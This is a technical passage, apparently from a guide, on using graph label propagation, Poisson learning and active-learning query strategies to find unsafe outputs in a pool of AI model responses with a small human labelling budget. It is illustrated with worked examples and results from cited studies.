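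Zhu and colleagues deal with doubtful labels by attaching an extra node to the output and putting the label there. The output's own score is then free to move. They use the same device to bring in a classifier's predictions:

f_u = (I − (1 − η)P_uu)⁻¹ ((1 − η)P_ul f_l + ηh_u)

P contains the walker's probabilities of moving between outputs, and h_u contains the classifier's predictions. At every step, the walker has a probability η of stopping and taking the classifier's prediction for the current output. With η = 0.1, the combination distinguished odd from even handwritten digits better than either method alone. A team that already has a safety filter could use the filter's predictions this way, which would also give some information about outputs far from any seed.

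### Why scores flatten when labels are few

With very few labels, a walker in a large, well-connected graph takes so many steps to reach one that where they started no longer matters. The time a random walk needs to forget its starting point is called its mixing time. After that, the chance of stopping at a given seed depends mostly on the seed's degree, so walkers from all over the graph have nearly the same chance of stopping at an unsafe label. Calder and colleagues show that the scores settle close to

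Σ d_i y_i / Σ d_i

where both sums cover only the labelled outputs, d_i is an output's degree and y_i its label. The seeds stand out as sharp spikes, since their own scores are fixed. In a simulation with 10,000 random points in a square, one labelled 0 and one labelled 1, most scores were very close to 0.5.

The method can return such a useless answer because a flat score adds nothing to the sum it minimises, and a spike adds only the terms for the few edges around one seed. *Statistical Analysis of Semi-Supervised Learning* (Nadler, Srebro and Zhou, 2009) proves that in two or more dimensions, the solution becomes uninformative as the number of unlabelled points grows and the number of labels stays fixed. Adding more outputs to the pool without labelling more of them can therefore make the scores worse.

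Suppose the team has labelled 100 outputs, 5 of them unsafe. If the seeds have similar degrees, the background score is about 0.05. Now take an unread output with ten equally weighted neighbours, where one is an unsafe seed and the other nine have the background score. Its score is (1 + 9 × 0.05)/10, or 0.145, which is nearly three times the background but still below a cut-off of 0.5. The effect is weaker in small, tight groups, because a walker usually meets the group's own seed before leaving.

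Calder and colleagues found that the flattened scores still held useful information. They tested this on MNIST, a set of 70,000 images of handwritten digits. With one label for each of the ten digits, plain propagation classified 16% of images correctly, not much better than guessing. Subtracting the background constant from the scores raised this to 85.9%. With 16 labels per digit, or 0.23% of the images, plain propagation reached about 95% without this correction.

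With two classes, subtracting a constant only moves the cut-off and doesn't change the order of the scores. Flattening is therefore much less of a problem for a team that ranks its outputs and reads from the top than for one that flags everything scoring above 0.5.

### Poisson learning and other remedies

Poisson learning, which Calder and colleagues proposed, removes the background by design. It doesn't fix the scores of labelled outputs. Instead, each unsafe seed acts as a source and each safe seed as a drain. For two classes, the unsafe score u satisfies

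Σ_j w_ij (u_i − u_j) = y_i − ȳ

at labelled outputs, where ȳ is the average label, and the same sum equals 0 everywhere else. With 5 unsafe labels out of 100, each unsafe seed puts in 0.95 and each safe seed takes out 0.05, so the totals cancel at 4.75. The calculation is again repeated averaging, except that each seed adds (y_i − ȳ)/d_i to its own score in every round. In terms of random walks, walkers now set out from the seeds carrying their labels, and the method records where they go before they forget where they started. It usually needs between 100 and 500 rounds.

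A positive score now means an output is closer to the unsafe seeds, and a negative score means it is closer to the safe seeds, so the scores are no longer probabilities. In the original six-node example, with only A and F labelled, A, B and C score 2.83, 2.67 and 2.50, while D, E and F score −2.50, −2.67 and −2.83. Almost all the difference between A and F falls across the weak edge between the triangles.

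On MNIST with one label per digit, Poisson learning averaged 90.2% accuracy over 100 random choices of labels, with a standard deviation of 4.0 points. Copying the label of the nearest labelled image along the graph gave 55.8%. On a similar collection of clothing images, Poisson learning got 60.8% and plain propagation 18.4%. On small colour photographs, they got 40.7% and 10.4%. Plain propagation improves quickly with more labels, reaching 82.3% on the clothing images with 160 labels per class. All of these collections have classes of similar size, and every class had at least one label. A pool in which 1% of outputs are unsafe, spread over many small groups, is harder because some of those groups will have no labels.

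Other methods change the sum. Some use a power p higher than 2, which penalises sudden jumps relatively more. With p = 2, ten steps of 0.1 add a tenth as much to the sum as one jump of 1, but with p = 4 they add only a thousandth as much, so these methods favour spreading the change out more strongly. These p-Laplacian methods have been slow on large graphs, and *A Near-Linear-Time Solver for Graph p-Laplacian Semi-Supervised Learning via Continuation in p* (2026) offers a faster way to compute them. It also says that large industrial systems for detecting spam and abuse already rely on ordinary label propagation. *Optimizing Classification of Infrequent Labels by Reducing Variability in Label Distribution* (2025) adds a term that rewards variation in the scores. It reports that combining this term with Poisson learning was the most accurate of the methods it compared on clothing images,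 with the largest gains when labels were scarcest.

The position of the seeds can cause errors too. *Graph-based Semi-Supervised Learning via Maximum Discrimination* gives an example with two overlapping groups and five labels, three in one group and two in the other. One of the three lies near the middle and shifts the boundary into the neighbouring group, because walkers reach it first. The paper's alternative is to look for scores that vary smoothly over the graph and rank labelled examples of one class above those of the other, without fixing any of the scores. Safety teams are likely to have lopsided seeds, since most of their early labels will be "safe".

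Among the older methods, Poisson learning is a sensible default when labels are scarce. *Follow the Geometry, Not the Model* (2026) found it the strongest classical method in its own tests of learning from very few labels. The paper's new method, VAST, spreads the labels and then trains a classifier on the result. The classifier can score new outputs as they arrive, whereas Poisson learning has to solve its whole system of equations again.

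Graph neural networks, which learn from both the embeddings and the edges, are another option. *Semi-Supervised Learning on Graphs using Graph Neural Networks* (Chen, Donnat and colleagues, 2026) points out that classical propagation often ignores the features of individual nodes. But according to the p-Laplacian paper, graph neural networks overfit when there are very few labels, and a team with a few dozen unsafe examples is probably in that position.

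### Choosing a cut-off

Even with plenty of labels, 0.5 can be a bad cut-off. Zhu and colleagues tried to separate images of the digit 1 from images of the digit 2, with 1,100 of each. The scores were mostly close to 1, so a cut-off of 0.5 put most of the images in one class, although the ranking was useful. Their correction, class mass normalization, uses q, the share of outputs that should be unsafe. It labels an output unsafe if

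q f_i / Σ f > (1 − q)(1 − f_i) / Σ (1 − f)

where the sums cover all unlabelled outputs. If q is 1% and the average score is 0.05, the scores are too high overall, and the rule moves the cut-off to 0.84. If the average score is 0.002, the cut-off drops to 0.17. On the digits, this improved accuracy considerably. It helped less with messages from online newsgroups, where plain propagation already did much better than the simple classifiers in the comparison. Zhu and colleagues suggest that propagation did well there because people quote earlier messages, which links the two ends of a long thread through the messages in between. Twenty rewordings of the same bad answer might form a similar chain.

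The weak point of this correction is q, which the team has to estimate from its audit sample. Three unsafe outputs in 300 are consistent with a true share anywhere from about 0.2% to 2.9%. With an average score of 0.05, the cut-off could then range from 0.96 down to 0.64.

Calder and colleagues correct for class sizes by multiplying each class's Poisson score by a positive weight. With only two classes, this never changes which class scores higher. The safe score is always exactly minus the unsafe score, so the positive one stays larger whatever the weights are.

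Choosing the cut-off by reading outputs is more reliable. The team can sort the unread outputs by score, divide them into bands, and read 20 random outputs from each of the top few bands. If 16 of the 20 in the top band are unsafe, precision there is probably between 56% and 94%. The team can then flag each band that meets its standard. This uses perhaps 60 of its 700 labels, which also become seeds for the next round.

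### When to abstain

Label propagation should leave some outputs unlabelled. A score of 0.5 alone doesn't show whether an output lies between an unsafe seed and a safe one or whether hardly any information has reached it. In the first case, a reviewer who reads the output may settle where the boundary lies, while in the second the output belongs to an unexplored region.

Klees and colleagues keep track of the amount of information as well as its direction. Their version of label spreading takes one human label at a time, spreads it on its own and adds the result to a running total for that class. The estimate for output q is

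p̂_q = Σ_j K(q, i_j) c_j / Σ_j K(q, i_j)

where i_j is the output that received the jth label, c_j is that label, and K(q, i_j) is the entry of (I − αS)⁻¹ that measures how strongly the two outputs are connected. The denominator shows how much labelling information has reached output q. The method also accepts conflicting labels from different reviewers on the same output, which is useful when a written rule leaves room for disagreement.

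If no information reaches an output, the method gives every class the same probability, which is 0.5 when there are two classes. In a pool where 1% of outputs are unsafe, that default would rank unexplored outputs above most of the rest, so the team should mark unexplored outputs as unjudged. Among outputs with enough information, a workable rule is to flag those with a high score and clear those with a low score, leaving all other outputs for later batches. Any unsafe outputs still unjudged at the end count as missed when the team calculates recall.

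Klees and colleagues prove that their estimates become accurate as the pool grows, even if the share of items with a label shrinks to zero. The proof assumes that labels change smoothly across the embedding space, and the method picks items to label at random. The proof also requires the number of labels to grow as n^(1 − 1/(2(d+1))) log n, where n is the size of the pool and d is the number of embedding dimensions. With embeddings cut down to 10 dimensions, the exponent is about 0.95, so the number of labels needed grows almost as fast as the pool. The theorem supports the method in principle, but it doesn't show that 700 labels are enough for 100,000 outputs.

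Klees and colleagues ran their experiments on images, mostly with one label for every ten images. At that rate, the running example would need 10,000 labels. The best α differed between collections. On traffic signs, raising α from 0.5 to 0.99 cut the typical error in the estimated class probabilities from 0.193 to 0.088, but on a standard collection of photographs 0.9 did slightly better than 0.99. A safety team would therefore have to tune α on its own labels. Klees and colleagues also warn that the estimates can be overconfident where one class dominates, as safe outputs would in most of a pool that is 99% safe.

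### A test on toxic comments

*Leveraging the Structure of Pre-trained Embeddings to Minimize Annotation Effort* (Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Quattoni, 2024) reports the most relevant test of spreading labels over text embeddings. The test used comments written by people, not model outputs, from two collections with toxicity labels. Wiki Toxic has a pool of 160,000 Wikipedia comments, 9.6% of them toxic, and Civil Comments has a pool of 1.9 million, 8% toxic.

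Their method, GLPE, is simpler than the harmonic solution because it has no edges between unread comments. It works in four steps:

1. It embeds every comment with BERT, an early and fairly small language model.
2. It calculates each unread comment's average similarity to the toxic seeds and, separately, to the non-toxic seeds.
3. It ranks the comments by these averages and gives provisional labels to only 4,000 of them, split between the classes in the same proportion as the seeds.
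4. It trains a BERT classifier on the seeds and the provisional labels together.

An iterated version adds the provisional labels 100 at a time and treats each new group as extra seeds.

The table shows the area under the precision-recall curve for the final classifiers, averaged over five runs, with standard deviations in brackets. This measure summarises precision at every level of recall. A perfect ranking scores 100, and a random one scores about the percentage of toxic examples, which is 9.6 or 8. "Random-walk propagation" refers to the same BERT classifier trained on labels produced by the classical method.

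| Method | Wiki Toxic, 100 labels | Wiki Toxic, 200 labels | Civil Comments, 100 labels | Civil Comments, 200 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT trained on the seeds alone | 37.5 (13) | 44.8 (10) | 9.3 (2.5) | 8.4 (3.6) |
| Random-walk propagation | 17.5 (4.2) | 14.4 (6.3) | 19.7 (18) | 8.7 (1.3) |
| GLPE | 54.3 (11) | 62.3 (2.4) | 20.7 (9.5) | 28.5 (7.5) |
| Iterated GLPE | 60.3 (5.3) | 64.2 (2.6) | 14.6 (4.5) | 18.6 (6.3) |

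With 100 labels on Wiki Toxic, the spreads for GLPE and plain BERT overlap, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The result with 200 labels is clearer. On Civil Comments, every method did badly. GLPE's 28.5 is well above chance but would leave reviewers with a poor ranking. The iterated version did worse than the simple one, perhaps because early mistakes became seeds for later ones.

Classical propagation made the Wiki Toxic classifier worse than it was with no extra labels. It labelled all of the roughly 159,500 unread comments and got 9.6% wrong, exactly the share that are toxic. Labelling every comment non-toxic would produce the same error rate, so this looks very much like the flattening problem. The same method scored 78.3 with 100 labels at separating world news from other news, against 31.8 for BERT alone. That may be because world news is a topic, and embeddings usually capture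 topics better than toxicity.

GLPE avoided most of these errors by labelling so little. Of its 4,000 provisional labels on Wiki Toxic, about 8 (0.2%) were wrong. On Civil Comments, about 224 of 4,000 (5.6%) were wrong, in a set where only around 320 should have been marked toxic. The comparison is a little unfair to classical propagation, because Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Quattoni made it label everything and didn't test it with a corrected cut-off, an option to abstain or Poisson learning. They also cite a 2020 hate speech study by D'Sa and colleagues that reached a negative conclusion about random-walk propagation over embeddings.

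Better embeddings would probably improve all these results. On a collection of medical abstracts, replacing BERT's embeddings with those of Llama 2, a larger model from 2023, raised GLPE's accuracy with 100 labels from 15.3% to 24.5%. The rarity of unsafe outputs is a harder problem, because GLPE can't measure similarity to unsafe seeds until it has some. A hundred random labels include about ten toxic comments on Wiki Toxic, but only about one unsafe output in a pool where 1% are unsafe.

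## Choosing the first outputs to label

If 1% of outputs are unsafe, the chance that 100 random outputs include no unsafe one is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The team would have to read 299 random outputs to have a 95% chance of finding at least one unsafe output.

If the first batch contains no unsafe outputs, propagation gives a score of 0 to every output it reaches. Uncertainty sampling, which picks the outputs whose labels are most in doubt, doesn't help, because it can't rank outputs with identical scores. To get past this cold start, the team needs information other than labels.

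A poor first batch can also distort later ones. *DEUCE* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2024) discusses the "missed cluster effect", in which active learning neglects whole classes or clusters after an unrepresentative start. If the first unsafe outputs all concern hacking, the scores will lead reviewers to more outputs about hacking, and the reviewers may never read the cluster about medication.

### Choosing from the pool alone

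Random selection is the simplest choice. It needs no embeddings, so bad embeddings can't affect it, but it wastes labels on common kinds of output. If 40,000 of the outputs are refusals, about 40 of the first 100 labels will go to refusals, and the batch will have only a 2% chance of including any of a group of twenty unsafe answers.

Reading one random output per cluster spreads the labels more evenly. It works best if most clusters are wholly safe or wholly unsafe. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) offers some support for this, since in its tests unsafe inputs and harmless but unfamiliar ones fell mostly in different clusters. However, the tests used model inputs rather than outputs, and the labelled sample contained a fixed share of the unsafe ones, which a team without labels can't arrange.

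A team can also read the most typical output in each cluster. Hacohen, Dekel and Weinshall (2022), in *Active Learning on a Budget*, introduced this strategy as TypiClust. They define typicality as the inverse of the average distance to an item's K nearest neighbours:

Typicality(x) = 1 / ((1/K) Σ ‖x − x_i‖)

The sum covers the K neighbours, and TypiClust uses K = 20. To add B labels to the L it already has, TypiClust divides the data into L + B clusters, so at least B clusters contain no label. It then picks the most typical item from each of the B largest unlabelled clusters. In a test on small photographs, picking a random item from each cluster did worse. Picking typical items without clustering also did worse, because the most typical items are often near copies of one another.

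Twenty versions of the same bad answer could score well on typicality because they lie close together. But if the team divides 100,000 outputs into 100 clusters, each cluster has 1,000 outputs on average, and the team reads only the most typical one. That may well be a stock refusal, if refusals are packed more densely than the bad answers in the same cluster.

Coverage strategies try to leave no output far from a labelled one. The best-known, CoreSet, repeatedly picks the output farthest from those already chosen. The farthest outputs may belong to rare groups, but they may also just be oddities, such as garbled or truncated responses.

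*No Free Lunch in Active Learning* (Rauch, Wirth and colleagues, 2025) compared methods of choosing the first batch on ten text classification tasks, using embeddings from seven language models. TypiClust performed best most often for batches of up to about 250–300 labels, after which random selection became competitive. CoreSet was consistently worse than random. The gain from TypiClust was large on a task with 77 kinds of banking query and marginal on a task with two classes. Safety labelling has two classes, but "unsafe" includes many unrelated kinds of answer, so it is hard to know which result applies.

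### Typical outputs first, uncertain outputs later

Hacohen and colleagues explain the early advantage of typical items with a model in which some of the data are easier to learn than the rest. In their example, 80% of items lie in an easy region and 20% in a hard one, where the same improvement takes ten times as many labels. With m₁ labels in the easy region and m₂ in the hard one, the total error is

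0.8 e^(−m₁) + 0.2 e^(−0.1 m₂)

The first labels are more useful in the easy region because it contains most of the items and each label there is more informative. As the error in that region approaches zero, extra labels become more useful in the hard region. In an example with an invented error curve and labels initially split 80 to 20, this change happens at about five labels. The best strategy for a small budget can therefore be the opposite of the best one for a large budget.

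Hacohen and colleagues tested whether choosing the most uncertain examples fails early only because a barely trained model can't measure its uncertainty. They trained a network on all the labels in the photograph collection and used its uncertainty to choose examples for a new network. Choosing the most uncertain examples still worked badly when the new network had few labels.

Later studies mostly support this order but differ on when to switch. Machnio, Nielsen and Mehdipour Ghazi (2026), in *A Mechanism-Driven Theory of Phase Transitions in Active Learning*, found that on collections of images, typical examples were most useful at first, then examples that broadened coverage, then uncertain examples. On photographs in 100 classes, the first switch came at 6,700 labels for a network trained from scratch, but at 700 when the classifier used embeddings from a pretrained model. TypiClust also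 depended heavily on the embeddings. On another collection, it passed 50% accuracy with one set of embeddings and barely beat random selection with another.

*Uncertainty Herding* (Bae, Oliveira and Sutherland, 2024) combines uncertainty and coverage in one method, because the line between a small and a large budget varies by problem. *How to Select Which Active Learning Strategy is Best Suited* (2023) instead tests whether a team's budget is small or large before choosing a strategy. A safety team with 700 labels for 100,000 outputs, few of them unsafe, should probably assume that its budget is small.

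### When one class is rare

TypiClust favours large clusters, which is a problem if the outputs the team wants are in small ones. Hacohen and colleagues report that it still did best on an unbalanced set of photographs when labels were few, but Guo and colleagues got a different result on text. They used TREC, a set of 5,452 questions divided unevenly among six types, and trained a classifier on the first batch each strategy chose. The table shows the classifier's accuracy in percent, averaged over ten runs.

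| Labels | Random | CoreSet | TypiClust | DEUCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 49.0 | 47.1 | 42.0 | 70.2 |
| 64 | 69.1 | 75.7 | 72.6 | 82.2 |
| 128 | 85.6 | 87.6 | 83.0 | 92.1 |

The DEUCE method gets information about the classes before anyone has labelled any texts. It has a pretrained language model predict each text's class by filling in a blank, and measures how uncertain each prediction is. It then builds a graph that links texts with similar embeddings or similar predictions. It picks several sets of texts that lie far apart in the graph and keeps the set with the most uncertainty.

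The guesses explain only part of the gain. When Guo and colleagues replaced them with random guesses, accuracy on TREC with 32 labels fell from 70.2% to 64.9%, which was still well above the accuracy with random selection. A safety team could adapt the method by using a model judge's provisional verdicts as the guesses, so that the first batch it labels would vary in both subject and apparent safety.

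All these studies measured how accurate a classifier became, whereas the team in the running example mainly wants to find unsafe outputs. In *FunnelAL*, Rostami and Goodwin (2026) studied how to find images of a single class, such as one species of bird, starting from one example of the class and one of something else. Exploring uncertain images from the first rounds onward slowed the search on three benchmarks with accurate labels, using one of their two sets of embeddings. This suggests that a team with one confirmed unsafe output should read its close neighbours next. But the team needs a first example of each kind of unsafe output, and the pool's structure alone won't reliably supply them.

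### Past incidents and flagged outputs

Complaints, earlier test failures and outputs that caused real harm make good first seeds. The team can embed each incident alongside the pool and read the outputs closest to it, much as Google's ad system searched around known violations. Reviewers should check each incident against the current written rule, because the rule may have changed since the incident was first judged. Searching around incidents mainly finds repeats of known failures, so it is less useful for a new model that fails in new ways.

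Outputs flagged by a classifier or a model judge can include failures nobody has reported. In *AICompanionBench*, Ren, Ebrahimi and Ma (2026) used language models to select snippets for human review from 43,851 that users had posted on Reddit from their conversations with Replika. They ran three models on every snippet, then three more on the 8,666 that at least two of the first three had flagged as unsafe. They selected 1,595 snippets that four models had flagged, because the models disagreed more about these, and 700 that at least five had flagged. One person inspected these 2,295 snippets, about 5% of the total.

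This saved a lot of reading, but the human review left out all 35,185 snippets that failed the first screen, so it can't show how many unsafe conversations the models missed. In a later test on the labelled conversations, most models had trouble with subtle harms such as manipulation and often flagged harmless conversations. A first batch made up only of flagged outputs would probably have the same gaps.

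*Active Learning with Foundation Model Priors* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that a pretrained model's own verdicts on an unbalanced set of movie-review sentences had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each class) of 52.5%, when guessing would get 50%. Current language models handle movie reviews well, so the result may reflect the particular model and set-up. A team should still test its screening model on a few dozen cases with known labels before relying on it.

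The team should also limit how many flagged outputs it takes from any one cluster. *Enhancing Active Learning Performance with Initial Data Selection Based on Foundation Models* (2026) warns that a first labelled set that over-represents some classes can bias later rounds, particularly when the data are imbalanced.

### Synthetic seeds and SYNAPSE-G

A team with no incidents to draw on can have a language model write unsafe examples. Synthetic examples are also useful outside safety. *Learning Word-Level Explanations of Text Reuse in Latin Literature with Little Annotation* (2026) uses synthetic pairs of passages to teach a model how Latin authors reworked earlier texts, before anyone annotates a real pair.

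*SYNAPSE-G*, which Google researchers published in August 2025, uses a language model to write synthetic examples of the rare class, which serve as seeds. The system embeds the seeds together with the real, unlabelled texts, links similar texts in a graph, and spreads the seeds' labels over it. It then sends the real texts with the highest scores to a person or a model for labelling. The newly labelled texts become seeds for the next round.

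If all the seeds are unsafe, the score of every text connected to them would eventually rise to 1. But the system stops after a set number of rounds, so texts near the seeds can still score higher than distant ones.

The size of each batch depends on how well the last one did:

K = K₀ / p_prev

K₀ is the number of new positives the team hopes to find, and p_prev is the precision of the previous round. If K₀ = 20, a precision of 20% gives a batch of 100. A precision of 5% gives a batch of 400, which is more than half of the 700 labels in the running example. A precision of zero gives no usable batch size. A team with a fixed budget therefore needs to set a maximum batch size.

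*SYNAPSE-G* also analyses whether it is better for the seeds to be accurate or varied. In its simplified graph, every text has d neighbours. A text linked to one valid seed is positive with probability q₁, and a text linked to two is positive with the higher probability q₂. Validity, p, is the share of seeds that really belong to the rare class. Diversity is the number of different texts the valid seeds reach, per seed. Raising either one increases recall, and higher validity always increases precision. Greater diversity lowers precision if

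p > (2q₁ − q₂) / (1 + (q₂ − q₁)d)

and raises it if p is below that threshold.

Suppose d = 10, q₁ = 0.3 and q₂ = 0.51. The threshold is then 2.9%, so almost any sensible set of seeds is above it. With 90% of seeds valid and no shared neighbours, precision is 36%. If every neighbour is shared by two seeds, precision rises to 58%, because a text that resembles two unsafe examples is more likely to be unsafe than one that resembles only one. But the seeds then reach about half as many texts. The analysis also uses the same probabilities everywhere in the graph, so it doesn't capture the main reason for varying seeds in safety work, which is to reach separate groups of unsafe outputs.

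The most relevant test used 39,565 social-media comments, not model outputs. The rare class was comments that at least one annotator had marked as targeting transgender people (2,598 comments, or 6.5%). Llama 2 had written 1,000 comments on the dataset's topics, and the 19 that belonged to the rare class became the seeds.

Labelling 2.4% of the comments (about 950) found 28.6% of the positives (roughly 740), while labelling the same number at random would have found about 60. Raising the share labelled to 5% took about 1,000 more labels and found only about 320 more positives, for a total of 40.8%. The task was easier than most safety labelling, because the label recorded whom a comment targeted, which is closer to a topic than to a judgement about harm.

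The comparison method was logistic regression, a simple classifier that computes a probability from a weighted sum of the embedding's numbers. It started with the same 19 seeds plus 19 real comments known to be negative. In each round, it scored a limited number of unlabelled comments and sent the most likely positives for labelling. It had to score 8,000 comments per round, 20% of the data, to find about as many positives as *SYNAPSE-G*. It found more than *SYNAPSE-G* only when the limit on scored comments was very large or absent.

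A team with a pool of 100,000 outputs has little reason to impose such a limit. It has already computed the embeddings to build its graph. If each embedding has 768 numbers, scoring them all with logistic regression takes about 77 million multiplications, or a fraction of a second of computing. The graph's advantage in this test therefore matters mainly for pools of many millions or billions of outputs. The team can start from synthetic seeds with either method, and should try both.

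Google also used *SYNAPSE-G* in a project that checked content against a large number of abuse policies, many of which had few or no labelled examples. Google could build one large graph and reuse it with new synthetic seeds for each policy. This approach would suit a safety team whose written rule covers several kinds of harm, though the paper gives no accuracy figures for the project.

### A first batch for the running example

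Suppose the team's written rule covers ten kinds of harm, and it has a few past incidents and an existing safety classifier. It could divide its first 100 labels like this:

- 20 on synthetic examples, two for each kind of harm, to confirm that they break the rule
- 30 on the outputs closest to the confirmed examples and past incidents
- 30 on outputs the classifier flags, with at most one from each cluster
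- 20 on the most typical outputs in the largest clusters that still have no label

The synthetic examples aren't part of the pool, so the team shouldn't count them among the unsafe outputs it has found. Reading the typical outputs will mostly confirm that large groups are safe, which provides the safe seeds needed for propagation.

If the classifier catches 70% of unsafe outputs and wrongly flags 3% of safe ones, it will flag 700 unsafe outputs and 2,970 safe ones. About 19% of the flagged outputs are then unsafe, so reading 30 of them should turn up five or six unsafe ones. It is harder to predict how many of the outputs near incidents and synthetic examples are unsafe. Even if only one in ten of these 60 outputs were unsafe, the chance of finding none would be about 0.2%, assuming they are independent.

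A second reviewer should check every unsafe verdict in this batch, which takes 24 minutes for a dozen outputs. With 32 labels, DEUCE's average accuracy across six datasets fell from 71.2% to 60.0% when Guo and colleagues replaced 7% of the first labels with wrong ones.

Any unsafe outputs in the audit sample should not be used as seeds. If the first batch contains no unsafe outputs, the team should write different synthetic examples and search again before assuming the pool is safe.

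## Choosing the next outputs to label

After the first batch of 100, the team in the running example has 600 of its 700 labels left. It also has a few unsafe seeds, many safe ones and a propagated score for most of the pool. A query strategy uses this information to choose which outputs reviewers read next. Reading the outputs most likely to be unsafe finds the most violations per hour, while reading those with uncertain scores can do more to correct the scores of other outputs.

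### Uncertainty

Uncertainty sampling usually measures how doubtful an output's label is by its entropy:

H(x) = −Σ P(y|x) log P(y|x)

Here P(y|x) is the estimated probability that output x has label y, and the sum covers every possible label. A simpler measure is the margin, which is the probability of the most likely label minus that of the second most likely. The team reads the outputs with the smallest margins first.

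With two labels, margin and entropy rank outputs in the same order, because both depend only on how close the score is to 0.5. They can disagree if the team uses more labels to record the kind of harm. An output with probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 has a margin of 0 and an entropy of 0.69. One with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 has a margin of 0.1 and an entropy of 1.09. Margin sampling would label the first output before the second, and entropy sampling would do the reverse. In the text classification tests by Rauch and colleagues, no strategy was best everywhere. Margin sampling did very well on some tasks, while entropy was more consistent across tasks and embedding models.

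When unsafe outputs are rare, uncertainty sampling can work much like a search for them. If every unread output scores below 0.5, the one closest to 0.5 also has the highest score. The two approaches choose different outputs only after some groups rise above 0.5. The team should also measure uncertainty by distance from the cut-off it actually uses. With a cut-off of 0.17, an output scoring 0.18 is a close call and one scoring 0.5 isn't, but entropy ranks the second as more uncertain.

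### Uncertainty within clusters

If one answer about picking locks scores 0.5, thirty similar answers probably do too, and they could fill a batch. One way to avoid this is to divide the pool into clusters and label the output with the highest entropy in each.

*Active Learning for Robust and Representative LLM Generation in Safety-Critical Scenarios* tested this in 2024 on human-written Reddit posts in six categories: self-harm, medical advice, legal advice, financial advice, emergencies and not harmful. Each strategy started from the same 150 labelled posts and chose 100 more for human labelling, in five rounds of 20. GPT-3.5 then wrote five variants of each chosen post, which kept the post's human label. That gave 600 training items per strategy.

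The table shows how many of the 600 items were emergencies, the rarest category, and how well classifiers performed after training on the items. F1 combines precision and recall, and the study averaged it over the six categories. RoBERTa was the best of five small language models.

| Strategy | Emergency items | RoBERTa F1, human labels only | RoBERTa F1, with variants | Average F1 of five models, with variants |
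|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 12 | 64.2 | 67.2 | 64.0 |
| Most uncertain overall | 24 | 64.2 | 68.2 | 65.4 |
| CoreSet | 0 | 63.7 | 66.3 | 65.6 |
| Most uncertain in each cluster | 30 | 64.3 | 71.6 | 67.7 |

The paper's text gives the best scores as 71.5 for cluster-based choice and 66.0 for random choice. But in its table the 66.0 belongs to a different model, and RoBERTa scored 67.2 with random choice, so the gap is about 4.4 points. With human labels alone, the gap was 0.1 points for RoBERTa, but the average gain over the five models was 3.8.

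The difference in emergency counts could also be due to chance. Each post came with five variants, so 30 items against 12 means about five posts against two. Emergencies made up 3% of the test set. If the pool had the same share, 100 random posts would include five or more emergencies nearly one time in five. Each strategy produced only one set of posts, so the test can't show how much the result would vary from run to run.

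### Counting expected errors

A score of 0.5 means that an output is doubtful, but it doesn't show how many other outputs a label there would help to settle. Zhu, Lafferty and Ghahramani (2003), who also introduced the harmonic solution, dealt with this in *Combining Active Learning and Semi-Supervised Learning Using Gaussian Fields and Harmonic Functions*. If the team flags everything above 0.5, its chance of being wrong about output i is the smaller of f_i and 1 − f_i. The expected number of errors among the unread outputs is

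R = Σ min(f_i, 1 − f_i)

For each candidate k, the strategy calculates R as if the reviewer had labelled k unsafe, and again as if the reviewer had labelled it safe. It then averages the two results using the candidate's current score:

R_k = f_k R(k unsafe) + (1 − f_k) R(k safe)

The team reads the candidate with the lowest R_k.

The six-node graph, in which A is labelled unsafe and F safe, shows how this differs from uncertainty sampling. We add four unread outputs, G, H, I and J. G, H and I are linked to one another with weight 1, and G is also linked to A and F with weight 0.1 each. J is linked only to A and F, also with weight 0.1 each. All four score 0.5 because each is connected equally strongly to A and F, either directly or through G. B, C, D and E keep their old scores because the new edges touch the old graph only at A and F, whose labels are fixed.

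The four new outputs account for 4 × 0.5 = 2 expected errors, and the old ones add 0.18, for a total of 2.18. Suppose a reviewer reads G. A random walk from H or I can reach a labelled output only by going through G, so both scores rise to 1 if G is unsafe and fall to 0 if G is safe. In either case the group's expected errors drop from 1.5 to 0:

R_G = 0.5 × 0.68 + 0.5 × 0.68 = 0.68

Reading J changes only J's own score:

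R_J = 0.5 × 1.68 + 0.5 × 1.68 = 1.68

Labelling G therefore removes 1.5 expected errors and labelling J removes 0.5, although uncertainty sampling ranks them equally. Labelling H or I removes 1.41, because G's weak edges to A and F would leave G's label slightly uncertain.

The team doesn't need to solve the whole graph twice for each candidate. If y is the new label, every other score changes to

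f_i + (y − f_k) h_ik

where h_ik is the probability that a random walk from i reaches k before it reaches any labelled output. Finding these probabilities takes one round of propagation per candidate. At the eight seconds or so that Calder and colleagues reported for a similar calculation, checking all 100,000 outputs would take about nine days. Checking a shortlist of 200 would take 27 minutes.

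The formula treats missing an unsafe output and wrongly flagging a safe one as equally bad. A team that considers a miss ten times worse can replace each term with min(10 f_i, 1 − f_i), which is largest when f_i is about 0.09 instead of 0.5.

### Variance reduction

Variance reduction also favours outputs that are informative about many others, but it ignores the labels reviewers have given. It treats the scores as normally distributed quantities and asks how much of their total variance a label would remove. For candidate k, the answer is

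V_k = v_k Σ h_ik²

The sum includes k itself, for which h = 1. The variance v_k of k's score is the kth diagonal entry of (D_uu − W_uu)⁻¹, which also appears in the harmonic solution. The table compares the three measures on the extended graph.

| Output read | Current score | Entropy (bits) | Expected errors removed | Variance removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 15.0 |
| H or I | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.41 | 15.1 |
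| J | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 5.0 |
| C | 0.94 | 0.32 | 0.06 | 0.8 |

Since V_k depends only on the graph and on which outputs have labels, the team can plan a whole batch before anyone reads it. But weakly linked outputs have very high variance. If J's edges had a weight of 0.01 instead of 0.1, reading J would remove 50 units of variance and J would rank first. In a real pool, a garbled response that resembles nothing else could also rank first, so it makes sense to exclude nearly isolated outputs before choosing a batch.

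### Searching for the boundary

A team that is training a filter, or deciding which part of a mixed group to flag, needs to know where labels change. The S2 algorithm, which Dasarathy, Nowak and Zhu (2015), in *S2*, introduced, searches for those places directly. Its name is short for "shortest shortest path", and it has four steps:

1. Read random outputs until two connected ones have opposite labels.
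2. Find the shortest path between every unsafe output and every safe one, counting edges and ignoring their weights, and take the shortest of all these paths.
3. Read the output in the middle of that path.
4. Delete every edge that joins opposite labels, then go back to step 2. If no path joins opposite labels any more, read another random output.

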